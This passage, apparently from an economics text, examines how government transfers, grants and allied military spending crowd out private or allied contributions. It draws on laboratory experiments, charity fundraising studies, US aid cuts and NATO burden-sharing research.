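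Bolton and Katok removed this problem by using a dictator game, in which a donor decides how much money to give a recipient, who has no say. In one version, the donor started with $18 and the recipient with $2. In the other, they started with $15 and $5, as if a $3 tax on the donor had gone to the recipient. A pure altruist who gives at least $3 in the first version should give exactly $3 less in the second, and one who gives less than $3 in the first should give nothing in the second.

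Bolton and Katok found that the transfer crowded out 73.7% of private giving. Korenok and colleagues report the same result as a fall of 86 cents in the average gift, or 29% of the $3. The figures differ because many donors gave nothing in either version, and Korenok and colleagues divide the fall in the average gift by the full $3 even though those donors had nothing to cut. Bolton and Katok took the gifts of the $18 donors, reduced each by $3, or to zero if it was smaller than that, and compared the result with what the $15 donors actually gave. Their figure better measures how far behaviour departed from pure altruism.

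The evidence against complete crowding out was fairly thin. Bolton and Katok could not rule it out with the first 46 donors who had $15 (*p* = 0.11). They could do so only after adding 27 donors from a version with an earlier coin toss to decide who would be paid (*p* = 0.045, one-sided). Many donors split the money so that they and the recipient each ended up with $10, as pure altruists with a taste for equality would, so the departure from the theory came from other donors.

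Bolton and Katok's figure of 73.7% is close to Andreoni's 71.5%, but they warn that the similarity may be a coincidence, because the two studies calculated the rate differently. They also found that wording had a large effect on giving. With the same sums at stake, donors gave much more when the instructions described a "distribution task" than they had in an earlier experiment that described a game between Player A and Player B.

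According to Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues' summary, Eckel, Grossman and Johnston (2005) found that the offset was either zero or complete, depending on how the instructions described the tax. Someone who cares only about how much each side ends up with should react the same way to both descriptions. Eckel, Grossman and Johnston took the result as support for pure warm glow. It also means that an offset rate from one experiment may depend on a few words in the instructions.

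Other researchers kept Andreoni's type of game and changed the size of the tax. Chan, Godby and colleagues (1998), in *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods*, gave each of 60 students 20 tokens a round and put them in groups of three that changed after every round. The equilibrium was five tokens each. Every student played with a compulsory minimum of zero, three and five tokens at different times. The table gives the average contributions, first as the students made them and then with low choices raised to the levels that the minimums would have forced:

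| Compulsory minimum | Average contribution | Average if choices below 3 count as 3 | Average if choices below 5 count as 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.90 | 5.40 | 6.14 |
| 3 | 5.93 | 5.93 | 6.47 |
| 5 | 6.50 | 6.50 | 6.50 |

With a three-token minimum, the average contribution rose by 1.03 tokens, which implies an offset rate of about 66%. About half of the rise disappears when choices below three tokens are counted as three in both conditions. The rest is statistically significant, so Chan and colleagues confirmed incomplete crowding out in the comparison closest to Andreoni's. But when they compared the five-token minimum with either of the other two conditions, they could not reject complete crowding out. In the warm-glow model they tested, a larger tax should raise the total further, so they concluded that the model was inadequate.

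That conclusion may be too strong. With a minimum of five, only choices above five can show a difference, and 147 of the 240 choices that students made without a minimum were five or lower. The test therefore used much less information, so its failure to find an effect is weak evidence that there was none.

Later versions of the experiment came closer to complete offset. In *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis*, Sutter and Weck-Hannemann (2004) repeated Andreoni's conditions and found almost complete crowding out when they imposed the tax. They also let some subjects vote on the tax, and these votes predicted subjects' later contributions well only if the proposed tax was below the equilibrium contribution. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues report that Gronberg, Luccasen and co-authors found an offset of 90% in 2012, still far enough below 100% to reject pure altruism.

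*Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* tests Warr's theorem directly, using an unexpected transfer that made incomes in a group either more or less equal. Total contributions did not change, as the theorem predicts, but individuals adjusted their contributions by less than it requires. If a transfer of ten tokens leads the loser to give six less and the gainer to give six more, the total is the same as if both had adjusted by ten. People with a warm glow would behave roughly this way, since the loser is reluctant to give up the pleasure of giving and the gainer gets less extra pleasure as gifts grow. The total can therefore stay the same whether or not people feel a warm glow, and only the individual changes can distinguish the two cases.

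People also differ widely around the average. Korenok and colleagues asked 119 students to make 18 decisions each, varying how much the donor and the recipient started with and what it cost to give. They checked whether consistent preferences could explain each student's choices. Pure altruism could explain the choices of 40% of the students, and impure altruism those of 66%. The remaining third contradicted themselves at least once, though for most of them the contradictions were small. In a group that offsets 70% of a tax on average, some people may therefore offset all of it and others much less.

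### How the offset changes as others give more

Most of these experiments measured the offset at a single level of giving by others. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues showed why one measurement can't reveal people's motives. They used a utility function that gives weight α to the total and weight β to the person's own gift:

*U* = (1 − α − β) ln *x* + α ln *G* + β ln *g*

Suppose a researcher finds that someone with $40 offsets 80% of a funded increase when others give $10. That person might care much more about the outcome than the glow (α = 0.40, β = 0.10), weigh the two equally (α = β = 0.35), or care about the glow but not the outcome (α = 0, β = 0.80) and give a fixed 80% of whatever money they have. Infinitely many other combinations of α and β fit the same result.

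Impure altruists, who value both the outcome and the glow from giving, should offset less as others give more. The first few dollars' worth of books may make a big difference to a child who has none, while another book adds less to a large pile. The glow doesn't fade in the same way, so an impure altruist's reason for giving shifts from the outcome towards the glow. A pure altruist should offset a funded increase completely, however much others already give.

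The Pittsburgh experiment with books for children after a fire tested this prediction. The American Red Cross delivered the books, and because the foundation was each child's only other donor, Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues could set others' giving exactly. Besides raising the foundation's gift from $4 to $10, they raised it from $28 to $34:

| Foundation's gift | Offset of a funded increase | Offset of an unfunded increase |
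|---|---|---|
| From $4 to $10 | 97% | 64% |
| From $28 to $34 | 82% | 42% |

These figures allow for students who gave all or nothing and so could not adjust freely. Without that correction, the funded offsets are 94% and 77%. The researchers could reject complete offset at the higher level, but they would have found no sign of warm glow if they had tested only the smaller gifts. The fall in the unfunded rate is well supported (*p* = 0.013), while the evidence for a fall in the funded rate is weaker (*p* = 0.07).

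When the researchers estimated each student's preferences separately, they classified 43.5% as pure altruists, 38.8% as impure altruists and 9% as caring only about the glow. The average student put far more weight on the outcome than on giving itself. But the estimates imply that once others had given a child about $62, the glow would be almost the only reason left to give more. Further gifts from others would then have hardly any effect on what the student gave.

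A group's offset can be large even when each person reacts less strongly. Among ten contributors, individual cuts of 64 cents per dollar produce a group offset of about 94%, and cuts of 42 cents produce one of about 87%. The offset becomes modest only when individual cuts are very small, falling to about 32% at 5 cents per dollar. Warm glow can therefore greatly reduce the offset in a large group only if it accounts for nearly all of people's reason to give at the margin.

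### When one person gives first

In the tax experiments, the researchers imposed the increase. A country or company that acts alone is instead one of the players, and the others see its choice. Andreoni's payoff table can be used to work out what such a leader risks.

Suppose one of the three players, the leader, commits to five tokens instead of three. A partner who cares only about money will contribute about one token less for every two extra tokens from the others. Both partners therefore drop to two tokens each, and the total stays at nine. (If players could contribute fractions of a token, the partners would cancel only two thirds of the increase.) The leader's earnings fall from 61 cents to 35, while each partner's rise from 61 cents to 77.

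If both partners also play five tokens, each of the three earns 103 cents. But either partner could then earn 144 cents by dropping to one token, so matching the leader costs that partner 41 cents. A partner who matches anyway is a conditional cooperator, someone who gives more when others do even though giving less would earn more. *Reciprocity* (Sugden, 1984) proposes a theory of such behavior, in which people pursue their own interests but accept a rule against free riding while others are contributing.

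Conditional cooperation offers another explanation for Andreoni's tax result. The tax guaranteed every player that both partners would contribute at least two tokens. Andreoni suggested that generous people may hold back for fear that others will take advantage of them, and that the guarantee reduced this fear. If so, part of what looks like warm glow was a response to the guarantee. He also pointed to an experiment by Brookshire and co-authors, who gave one player an unusually large share of the benefits from contributing. That player gave more, which seemed to prompt others to give. Andreoni inferred that larger gifts from fellow players might crowd in contributions, whereas larger government contributions would crowd them out.

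Whether a leader's example can reduce followers' giving depends on the game. In the standard public-goods experiment, a player earns the most by giving nothing, whatever the others do. For example, suppose that each token costs the giver a penny and pays half a penny to each of three players, including the giver. A follower then loses half a penny by giving a token, whether the leader gave ten tokens or none. Followers who care only about money give nothing in either case, so the leader's gift can't reduce their giving. If followers give more after seeing a generous leader, that is good evidence of conditional cooperation. But it can't show whether they would still give more in a game like Andreoni's, where a leader's gift makes their own contributions less profitable.

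The sequential game that Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues ran did give followers a monetary incentive to make up for a first mover who gave little. Some followers still did not, which may be another sign that people dislike being taken advantage of. Here that dislike lowers contributions.

A leader may also change what others believe about the good. Bolton and Katok suggest that a larger government contribution could strengthen a charity's claim to be a worthy cause, or signal wider public concern and so make donors feel more obliged to give. They offer this as one reason offsets might be smaller outside the laboratory, where donors often know little about the cause. In the laboratory, students dividing money with other students learn almost nothing from how much the experimenter gave each of them.

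Many groups probably contain both kinds of follower. Suppose that in Andreoni's game one partner adds two tokens to match the leader's five, while the other, who cares only about money, withdraws two and drops to one. The offset rate is zero, as if neither had reacted. The total rises from nine tokens to eleven, but the leader's earnings fall from 61 cents to 54. In this game, leading raises the leader's earnings if both partners match, but not if only one does.

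## Government grants, foreign aid and private donations

Outside the laboratory, economists have mostly studied crowding out by measuring how much less private donors give to a charity when the government gives it one more dollar. Although taxes pay for the grant, it is closer to an unfunded increase than to a funded one. Taxpayers across the United States share the cost of a federal grant to a shelter in Ohio, and very few of them donate to that shelter, so its donors pay almost none of the cost. The basic model still predicts a nearly complete offset, because even a small charity may have a hundred donors who each cut back a little.

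An early test of crowding out used American public radio, which relies on both listeners' gifts and government money and is free to anyone within range. Kingma (1989), in *An Accurate Measurement of the Crowd-Out Effect, Income Effect, and Price Effect*, matched households' gifts with the government funding of their local station and found that an extra dollar of government money reduced donations by about 13 cents. This estimate became a benchmark, partly because nobody else had data that linked households to stations. But when Manzoor and Straub (2005), in *The robustness of Kingma's crowd-out estimate*, applied the same method to similar data from 1996, they could not reproduce his result.

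*An Empirical Test of Neutrality and the Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (Brunner 1997) used public radio to test Warr's theorem itself. Brunner compared 1986 donations to stations with the distribution of income in each listening area and found that donations were higher where incomes were more unequal. The model predicts this if many people in the area give nothing.

### Grants follow need

Comparing the government grants and private donations that charities receive can be very misleading, because both respond to need. Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, gives the example of a natural disaster, after which the government and private donors both want to give more to the Red Cross.

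Suppose a flood leads the government to add $500,000 to a shelter's grant. The flood alone would have led donors to give $300,000 more, but the grant reduces that increase by $250,000, so their gifts rise by only $50,000. The true offset rate is one half, yet an economist who looked only at the shelter's accounts would see grants and gifts rising together and might conclude that the grant had crowded gifts in. Popularity causes the same problem. Payne (1998) points out in *Does the government crowd-out private donations?* that donors are also voters. A cause that the public likes therefore tends to attract both grants and gifts.

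The usual remedy is an instrument, something that changes a charity's grants but doesn't affect its donations in any other way. For example, suppose some districts lose an influential member of Congress and get less federal money as a result, while local need and generosity stay the same. If shelters there lose $100,000 each in grants and their donations rise by $40,000 relative to shelters elsewhere, the offset rate is 40%. The method depends on the instrument affecting donations only through grants, which no statistical test can fully confirm.

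Payne followed 430 American non-profits, mostly providers of human services, from 1982 to 1992. With controls for the organisation and for the state's economy and politics, an extra dollar in grants was associated with a fall of only about one cent in donations. She then used an instrument for grants, the amount that governments paid directly to individuals in the same state through programmes such as food stamps and unemployment insurance. The estimated offset rose to 53 cents. The margin of error was wide, from 12 to 94 cents, but it excluded both zero and full offset.

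Payne's instrument is questionable because benefit payments rise in hard times, which may also affect donations directly. Her controls for unemployment, poverty and income should reduce this problem but may not eliminate it.

### Churches and the welfare state

A cleaner test became possible in 1996, when Congress made many non-citizens ineligible for food stamps and other benefits. Welfare spending then fell further in counties where more non-citizens lived. Hungerman (2005), in *Are church and state substitutes?*, used this difference as an instrument to test whether congregations in counties with larger cuts spent more on community projects. The study covered nearly 11,000 congregations of the Presbyterian Church (USA) between 1994 and 2000.

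For each dollar per resident that the government withdrew, Presbyterian congregations spent about 40 cents more per church member. About half of Americans belonged to a church, so if all churches responded as the Presbyterians did, they replaced about 20 cents of each dollar withdrawn. Hungerman's estimates range from 20 to 38 cents.

The congregations knew about the cuts, which their denomination had discussed at its national meeting. In a survey, 88% of its clergy expected welfare reform to increase demand on churches and other social services. Yet Hungerman found no significant change in members' giving. The churches must have found most of the extra money elsewhere, perhaps by spending less on other things. So the offset came from decisions by the organisations rather than their donors.

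In a later study, Hungerman examined how United Methodist churches responded when the government expanded Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled. The churches cut their charitable spending, but almost entirely in relatively homogeneous communities. He found only modest evidence of any offset in racially diverse ones. An average rate of offset may therefore be a poor estimate for any particular community.

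How much others already give also limits the offset. Gruber and Hungerman estimated in *Faith-Based Charity and Crowd Out during the Great Depression* that churches cut their charitable spending by 30% in response to the New Deal, the US government's relief and recovery programme of the 1930s. This offset only 3% of what the government spent. The two figures imply that church charity had been about a tenth the size of New Deal spending, so churches could have offset only about 10% even by ending all their charitable work. A low offset rate can therefore occur even when other contributors cut their giving sharply.

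### Crowding out the fundraisers

Most of these studies treat charities as passive recipients of donations. Andreoni and Payne, in *Do Government Grants to Private Charities Crowd Out Giving or Fund-raising?* (2003), asked whether grants might reduce charities' fundraising instead of people's willingness to give. In their model, willing donors don't give until someone asks them, and asking costs money. A grant makes donors want to give a little less, so each request brings in less and the charity makes fewer requests. Managers who dislike fundraising have another reason to cut back, because the grant lets them provide the same services with less fundraising. Donations could then fall even if donors gave only for the warm glow and ignored the grant.

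A grant can't reduce the charity's total resources in this model. If a charity responded to a grant by cutting its fundraising so much that it had less to spend than before, it would have to prefer less fundraising and less money to its original position. But it could have chosen that combination before the grant by asking for less, and it did not.

Andreoni and Payne tested the prediction about fundraising on the tax returns of 233 arts organisations and 534 social service organisations, filed between 1982 and 1998. An extra $1,000 in grants reduced fundraising spending by $265 at the arts organisations and by $54 at the social service ones. On average, grants cut fundraising by about half at the arts organisations and by about a third at the others.

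Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, measured how much of the total offset came from charities cutting their fundraising. They used the tax returns of 8,062 American charities from 1985 to 2002. Their instrument for grants was the seniority of each state's representatives in Congress, and their instruments for fundraising were each charity's debts and the cost of its premises. They reasoned that money troubles push managers to raise funds but are hard for donors to see.

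An extra $1,000 in grants reduced private donations by $757 and fundraising spending by $141. Each dollar of fundraising brought in about $5.64, so the fundraising cut alone reduced donations by about $800. Donors' direct response to the grant was therefore to give about $40 more. After the fall in donations and the savings on fundraising, the charities had $384 more to spend, an offset of about 62%.

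A charity may give up more than five dollars in donations to save one dollar on fundraising. Andreoni's explanation is that many charities set a funding goal for the year and more or less stop asking when they reach it, like the neighbour who wants a £200 path and nothing better. Watchdog groups also give low ratings to charities that spend a lot on fundraising, which discourages managers from spending more even when it would raise more than it costs.

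The 2011 estimates are imprecise. The standard error implies a 95% range from about 18 cents to $1.34 for the total offset. Leaving out one type of charity at a time produced estimates between 55 and 77 cents, while adding environmental or youth development charities raised the estimate above $1.20, although none of these differences was statistically significant. Fundraising's share of the offset was more stable, at 72% or more in every version that Andreoni and Payne reported.

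A study of more than 13,000 Canadian charities, which Andreoni summarises, found a similar result. Grants crowded out close to 100% of their value in private giving, and 64% of this crowding out came from changes in fundraising. Individuals who gave directly gave more after a grant, and the whole fall in individual giving came from fundraising events such as gala dinners.

Given these findings, an offset of 76 cents may not show that donors care about the total and not about who supplies it, because many donors may not have reacted to the grants at all. Horne, Johnson and Van Slyke found in 2005 that most donors don't know how much money charities get from the government. Andreoni and Payne suggest that governments could require charities to match part of a grant with new private donations. This would be feasible if charities had merely stopped asking for money, but much harder if donors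 were deliberately cutting back. An offset rate that depends on how fundraisers behave can't simply be applied to contributors who deal with each other directly, such as two governments.

### Why the estimates disagree

In *Government support and charitable donations*, de Wit and Bekkers (2017) reviewed the research and found that about two thirds of estimates were negative, meaning that donations were lower where government support was higher. The other third were positive. In experiments, an extra dollar of government support reduced donations by 64 cents on average, while in non-experimental data, donations were 6 cents higher.

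At least part of this gap probably comes from the way grants follow need and popularity. Three of the studies above compared grants and donations both with and without an instrument, and in each case the offset was close to zero until the researchers used one:

| Study | Offset per dollar, plain comparison | Offset per dollar, with an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, 430 non-profits | 1 cent | 53 cents |
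| Hungerman, Presbyterian churches | Less than 1 cent | 20 to 38 cents |
| Andreoni and Payne, 8,062 charities | −2.5 cents (crowding in) | 76 cents |

An average that includes many plain comparisons therefore tends to understate the offset. But this can't be the full explanation, because some careful field studies have also found crowding in. Andreoni, Payne and Smith studied more than 5,000 applications by British charities for grants from National Lottery money between 2002 and 2005. A panel scored the applications before choosing the winners, and sometimes funded one charity but not another with a similar score. The researchers compared how the incomes of successful and unsuccessful applicants changed. The grants did not completely crowd out other income, and charities with less than £1 million a year showed the strongest signs of crowding in. The benefit lasted well beyond the year of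 the award.

Andreoni gives two reasons why a grant might attract donations. It can signal that a charity is worth supporting, as Bolton and Katok also suggested, and it can get a large project started. If a new building is useless until it is finished, and no donor can pay for it alone, each may give nothing because they expect the others to give nothing. A large first grant makes completion likely enough for others to give. The British grants were for distinct projects that extended a charity's work, so they may have attracted more donations in this second way than a grant towards a shelter's running costs would.

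Donors also have to know about a contribution before they can react to it. Laboratory subjects are told exactly what others are giving, but donors outside the laboratory may hear about a contribution only if someone advertises it. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* describes a study of American states that used lottery revenue to fund education. Private donations to education fell by 8%, and heavier advertising of the lottery's contribution explained part of the fall.

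This more recent review concludes that crowding out outside the laboratory is usually small or incomplete, and that the studies with larger estimates attribute them to reduced fundraising. This describes donors' behavior fairly, but it could mislead someone who wants to know how much a grant adds to a charity's budget. If gifts fall by 76 cents for every dollar of grants, the charity loses that money whether donors cut back on their own or the charity reduced its fundraising.

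Studies that count donations to one cause may also miss money that donors move to other causes and time that volunteers withdraw. De Wit, Neumayr and colleagues (2018), in *Do Government Expenditures Shift Private Philanthropic Donations to Particular Fields of Welfare?*, found no association between government spending and the level of giving to different fields, and rejected the crowding-out hypothesis. But IZA World of Labor reports that in a comparison of 19 countries, higher public spending on core welfare services went with larger donations to other fields. If a donor moves $50 from a food bank to an orchestra because the state now feeds the poor, a study of the food bank alone would count $50 of crowding out, even though total giving hasn't changed. Another study in the same review, covering 24 rich countries between 1981 and 2000, found that people became less likely to volunteer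 when public social spending rose.

De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking, in *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, compared four theories of how government funding affects donations, based on donors' preferences, political institutions, signals of quality and charities' behaviour. They concluded that none adequately explains why the estimates vary so much.

### When a large contributor withdraws

If government funding crowds out contributions from others, cutting it should increase those contributions. The churches Hungerman studied did give more after welfare reform, but they replaced less than half of what the government had withdrawn. A second test came in the mid-1990s, when Congress sharply cut the budget of the National Endowment for the Arts (NEA), the federal arts funding agency. Dokko (2009), in *Does the NEA Crowd Out Private Charitable Contributions to the Arts?*, estimated that private donations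 to arts organisations rose by 50 to 60 cents for each dollar the organisations lost. The 2008 version of the paper had estimated an increase of between 60 cents and a dollar.

The arts organisations raised this money by spending about 25 cents more on fundraising for each dollar of grants they lost. Private donors replaced more than half of the lost funding, but after fundraising costs the organisations had only about 25 to 35 cents per lost dollar to spend on art.

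The United States made a far larger withdrawal in 2025, when it froze foreign aid, cancelled most programmes run by its aid agency, USAID, and then closed the agency. The US had given about $63 billion in 2024, roughly 30% of official aid from the main donor countries. As with the churches in the 1930s, private donors were too small to replace much of the lost aid. The Gates Foundation, one of the largest funders of global health, was spending about $9 billion a year. If the US had cut its aid by half, doubling the foundation's spending would have replaced less than a third of the loss.

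Other rich governments could have afforded to give more, but the largest remaining donors were not replacing the aid the US had withdrawn, and several were cutting their own. In June 2025 the OECD, which compiles the official figures, projected that total aid would fall by 9 to 17% that year, with Britain, France and Germany all giving less. Some governments did spend more. Nigeria's parliament, for example, added about $200 million to the country's health budget in February 2025 to make up for lost American money.

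This doesn't prove that their offset rate was zero. Total aid had already fallen by about 7% in 2024, before the American cuts, so other donors may have planned larger cuts for 2025 and reduced them after seeing clinics close. The American cuts may instead have led other donors to cut more, since a government may find it easier to cut aid when the largest donor has just done so. Researchers could try to tell these cases apart by checking whether the remaining donors moved money towards the countries and health programmes that had relied most on the US.

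Even that comparison would miss some of the American influence. In February 2025, Britain announced that it would cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to pay for more defence spending. Washington was then pressing its European allies to spend more on defence. The British cut may therefore have been partly a reaction to American defence policy rather than to the American withdrawal of aid.

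## Military spending in NATO

Governments in a military alliance can watch one another more closely than most donors to a charity can, because they are few, publish their budgets, and meet regularly to argue about who is paying too little. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) applied the theory of public goods to NATO, whose members promise to help defend any member that is attacked. If the alliance deterred the Soviet Union from attacking, every member was safer, including those that spent very little. Protecting one more country usually left the others about as safe as before. Belgium, for example, cost almost nothing extra to defend once NATO was defending Germany and France.

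### Big and Little Atlantis

In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, a government reacts to its allies' military spending as Tom reacted to Ruth's gravel, by cutting its own.

Suppose a country has a national income of $100 billion and wants 7% of its combined budget (its own income plus whatever its allies spend on defence) to go to defence. If its allies spend nothing, it spends $7 billion. If they spend $2 billion, its combined budget is $102 billion, so it wants $7.14 billion of defence and spends $5.14 billion itself. Each extra dollar from its allies reduces its own spending by 93 cents, until they spend about $7.5 billion and it spends nothing.

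Olson and Zeckhauser called the two countries in their example Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. If Little Atlantis is the country above, and Big Atlantis has the same tastes and twice the income, Big Atlantis would spend $14 billion on its own. That is more than Little Atlantis wants, so when the two form an alliance, Little Atlantis spends nothing and Big Atlantis pays for everything. Even with incomes as close as $100 billion and $95 billion, the richer country would spend about $6 billion and the poorer one about $1 billion.

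The model therefore predicts that larger allies will spend a larger share of their income on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser checked this against 1964 figures for 14 of NATO's 15 members, leaving out Iceland. The United States had the largest economy and spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, while Luxembourg had the smallest and spent 1.7%. The rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49, which was statistically significant, and figures for 1960 gave 0.64. The main exception was Portugal, which had the second-smallest economy but the second-highest share, at 7.7%. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, a conflict unrelated to NATO. Without Portugal, the 1964 correlation rises to about 0.73.

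NATO members also shared pipelines and supply depots, which they paid for in negotiated percentages, so an ally that wanted another depot paid only part of its cost. Smaller members tended to pay a larger share of their income for these facilities (a correlation of −0.54), the reverse of the pattern for military spending. Cost sharing may not be the whole reason, because the depots and pipelines were all in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the countries they stood in.

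These correlations fit the model, but they don't measure an offset rate. Figures for a single year can't show whether Belgium would have spent more if the United States had spent less. The United States also had military commitments outside Europe, so its high burden wasn't purely a contribution to NATO.

### Defence that stays at home

The simple model overstates free riding. It predicts that Luxembourg, with an ally as large as the United States, would spend nothing on its military, yet Luxembourg did spend. From the late 1970s, the economist Todd Sandler and co-authors developed an alternative, the joint-product model, in which the same military spending produces several kinds of benefit. All allies share in deterrence. They share less fully in the protection that troops provide, because a brigade guarding one border can't guard another. Other benefits go only to the country that spends,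 such as disaster relief, control of a colony or security against a neighbour that is also an ally.

Olson and Zeckhauser had already noticed that national benefits make allies spend more. They concluded that an alliance can have larger forces when its members distrust one another. Greece and Turkey, both NATO members since 1952, have long armed partly against each other.

A national benefit works like the warm glow of giving, because another country's spending can't supply it. Allied spending is therefore only a partial substitute for a country's own. Suppose that, in the example, 5 of the 7 percentage points reflect a taste for shared deterrence and the other 2 a taste for national benefits. Under the utility function that Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues used for donors, Little Atlantis then spends about $3.2 billion instead of nothing, and Big Atlantis spends about $12 billion instead of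 $14 billion.

The model also distinguishes how much a country free rides from how much it responds to changes in its ally's spending, which people often conflate. Suppose Little Atlantis has an ally that spends $800 billion, roughly what the United States does. Little Atlantis free rides heavily, spending about $2.1 billion instead of the $7 billion it would spend alone, and almost all of that $2.1 billion is for the benefits at home. But if the ally halved its budget, Little Atlantis would spend only about $14 million more, because $400 billion still buys far more deterrence than Little Atlantis would ever buy on its own.

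Doubt about whether the ally would fight has a much larger effect. If Little Atlantis thought there was a one in ten chance that its ally would provide no help, it would raise its own spending to about $2.6 billion. These numbers depend on the assumed tastes, but more generally, a small country may hardly react to changes in a large ally's budget and still react strongly to doubts that the ally will keep its promise.

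### How members respond to one another

Later researchers tracked NATO members' military spending over many years to see whether each country spent less when its allies spent more. They call any such reduction free riding, whether it offsets a few cents of each extra dollar the allies spend or nearly the whole dollar.

George and Sandler (2018), in *Demand for military spending in NATO, 1968–2015*, found free riding over the whole period and in the years since 1991 and since 1999, when the alliance had different members. The results barely changed across several measures of allied spending, including some that gave more weight to nearby allies. Distance mattered only after 1974, when NATO was relying less on the threat of all-out nuclear war and more on conventional forces. This fits the joint-product model, since an American missile can deter an attack on any ally from far away, but a tank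 has to be near the border it defends.

*A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels* (George and Sandler, 2024) found that, from 1991 to 2022, free riding was greatest for equipment, followed by operations and maintenance, and then personnel. One plausible reason is that spending on personnel brings more national benefits than spending on equipment. It provides jobs, and soldiers can help after a flood, while a country may be able to rely on an ally's aircraft without buying its own.

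Global studies tend to find the opposite. Skogstad's *Defence Budgets in the Post-Cold War Era* (2015) covered 124 countries over 16 years and found that countries had higher military burdens when their neighbours did. Goldsmith (2007) found a similar pattern for 120 countries in 1991.

These results may be consistent with the ones for NATO. A country's neighbours can include its enemies, and a country that arms against an enemy will spend more when the enemy does. The worldwide studies also mostly measure spending as a share of GDP, whereas George and Sandler's 2018 study measured spending itself. If a recession cuts every country's GDP by 5% and military budgets stay the same, spending as a share of GDP rises everywhere at once, which could look as if countries were reacting to each other.

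Allies also face the same threats, which creates the same problem that floods create for studies of charity. If a Russian build-up leads both Poland and Lithuania to spend more, their increases can look like crowding in even when each country has offset part of the other's increase.

### The rise in European spending

The same problem affects the recent sharp rise in military spending by NATO's European members. Their governments have had at least two reasons to spend more. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the United States has pressed them to take over more of Europe's defence.

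After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, NATO's members pledged to spend 2% of GDP on defence. At a summit in The Hague in 2025, they agreed on a new target of 5% by 2035. At least 3.5% of GDP is for core defence, such as troops and weapons, and up to 1.5% is for related spending, such as cyber security and protecting infrastructure. NATO reports that the European members and Canada together spent 1.4% of their GDP on defence in 2014 and 2.3% in 2025. In 2025, their spending rose by nearly 20% after inflation, or more than $90 billion at 2021 prices.

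The increase is continuing, though more slowly. *Defence Spending* (2026), by the Estonian think tank ICDS, reports figures that NATO published in July 2026. In these figures, European and Canadian spending is about $634 billion for 2026, or 2.53% of GDP, compared with about $850 billion for the United States. The European and Canadian share of the total rose from 30.3% in 2021 to about 36% in 2024 and 40.7% in 2025, and NATO expects it to reach 42.7% in 2026.

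Political pressure may inflate early spending figures. In March 2026, NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said that every member had met the 2% target in 2025 (Al-Monitor, 2026). The July figures, which used actual rather than planned spending, put Czechia, Slovenia and Albania below the target.

The largest economies no longer spend the largest shares of GDP on defence. According to ICDS, NATO expects five members to exceed 3.5% of GDP in 2026, with Lithuania and Estonia above 5%, Latvia and Poland slightly below 5%, and Greece at about 3.7%. The American figure is about 3.2%, according to The National (2026), down from 3.71% in 2014. Olson and Zeckhauser allowed for such exceptions, noting that a country on the enemy's border may value defence more than a distant one does. They also expected allies not to cut back in times of extreme danger, when a country may put all of any gain in income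 into defence. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American forces grew.

### An American gap or a Russian threat?

American military spending fell only slightly in 2025, to $838 billion, according to the German broadcaster DW. If European governments are filling a gap left by the United States, the gap isn't in total American spending. Dividing the European increase by that small fall would give an implausibly high offset rate.

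The share of that budget that Europe can count on has changed. By July 2026, the United States was planning to withdraw some of its forces from Europe. In August, The Brussels Times' *NATO faces shift as US pushes for ‘fairer’ security burden sharing* (2026) reported that a senior Pentagon official, Elbridge Colby, had briefed the allies on a review of American forces there. In October, the American envoy to NATO was trying to reassure them, as Euronews' *‘We still love you’* (2026) reported. In the Little Atlantis example, this kind of doubt matters much more than a budget cut.

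Olson and Zeckhauser thought that an American threat to abandon its allies would not be very credible, because the United States would suffer too if they fell. They also thought that appeals to fairness would fail, because small contributions served the smaller allies' interests. The pledge in The Hague may mean that European governments now take the threat seriously, but they made it in the fourth year of a major war in Europe, which may also explain it.

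The timing somewhat supports the Russian explanation. According to DW, European and Canadian spending also rose by more than 19% in 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. His second administration's actions can't have caused that increase, though some governments may have been preparing for his return. Sandler, in *NATO*, credits the 2022 invasion with uniting the alliance and prompting Germany and others to promise large increases. Surveys of Germans in 2021 and 2022 also suggest that Russia was the main reason public support for defending NATO's eastern members grew.

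Other figures look more like a response to pressure. DW listed ten members, including Belgium, Canada, Spain, Portugal and Italy, that reported spending between 2.00% and 2.05% of GDP in 2025. Ten governments that had each weighed the Russian threat independently would be unlikely to settle on almost the same number, so they were probably trying to meet the target. WTOP News' *Trump won big spending promises from NATO last year* (2026) likewise reported that members had largely accepted Trump's demands at The Hague.

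A government may spend more to fill a gap because it expects the United States to do less, or it may give in to pressure and spend more to persuade the United States to stay. Euronews' *NATO leaders to affirm record defence spending as US plans drawdown* (2026) reported that European governments hoped large spending announcements would ease Trump's anger at their refusal to support his war with Iran. If the United States left for good, the first reason to spend would become stronger and the second would disappear.

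The countries closest to Russia have raised military spending fastest, but this doesn't show whether they are responding to the Russian threat or to a possible American withdrawal. Both explanations predict this pattern, because these countries face the greatest danger from Russia and have the most to lose if American troops leave.

The types of equipment governments buy may be more informative. If governments are replacing American forces, they should favour what those forces now provide, such as refuelling aircraft and early-warning radar planes. At its Ankara summit in July 2026, NATO announced joint purchases of both, along with long-range surveillance drones. These purchases are consistent with replacing American forces, though the equipment would also be useful in a war that the United States joined.

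A better test would compare allies that face a similar Russian threat but lose different amounts of American protection. Suppose the Pentagon, after its review, removes an American brigade from one country on the eastern flank but keeps one in another. If the first country then raises its planned spending by more than the second, that would be evidence that it is replacing American forces. The comparison would work only if the Pentagon's choice did not depend on the countries' own budgets. If it withdrew troops from a country because that country was already planning to spend more, the withdrawal would not explain the increase.

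A lasting peace in Ukraine could provide another test if European governments came to see Russia as less dangerous while American forces kept leaving Europe. Spending driven mainly by the Russian threat should then fall below current plans, while spending meant to replace American forces should stay closer to them.

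## Emission cuts by one country and the response of other governments

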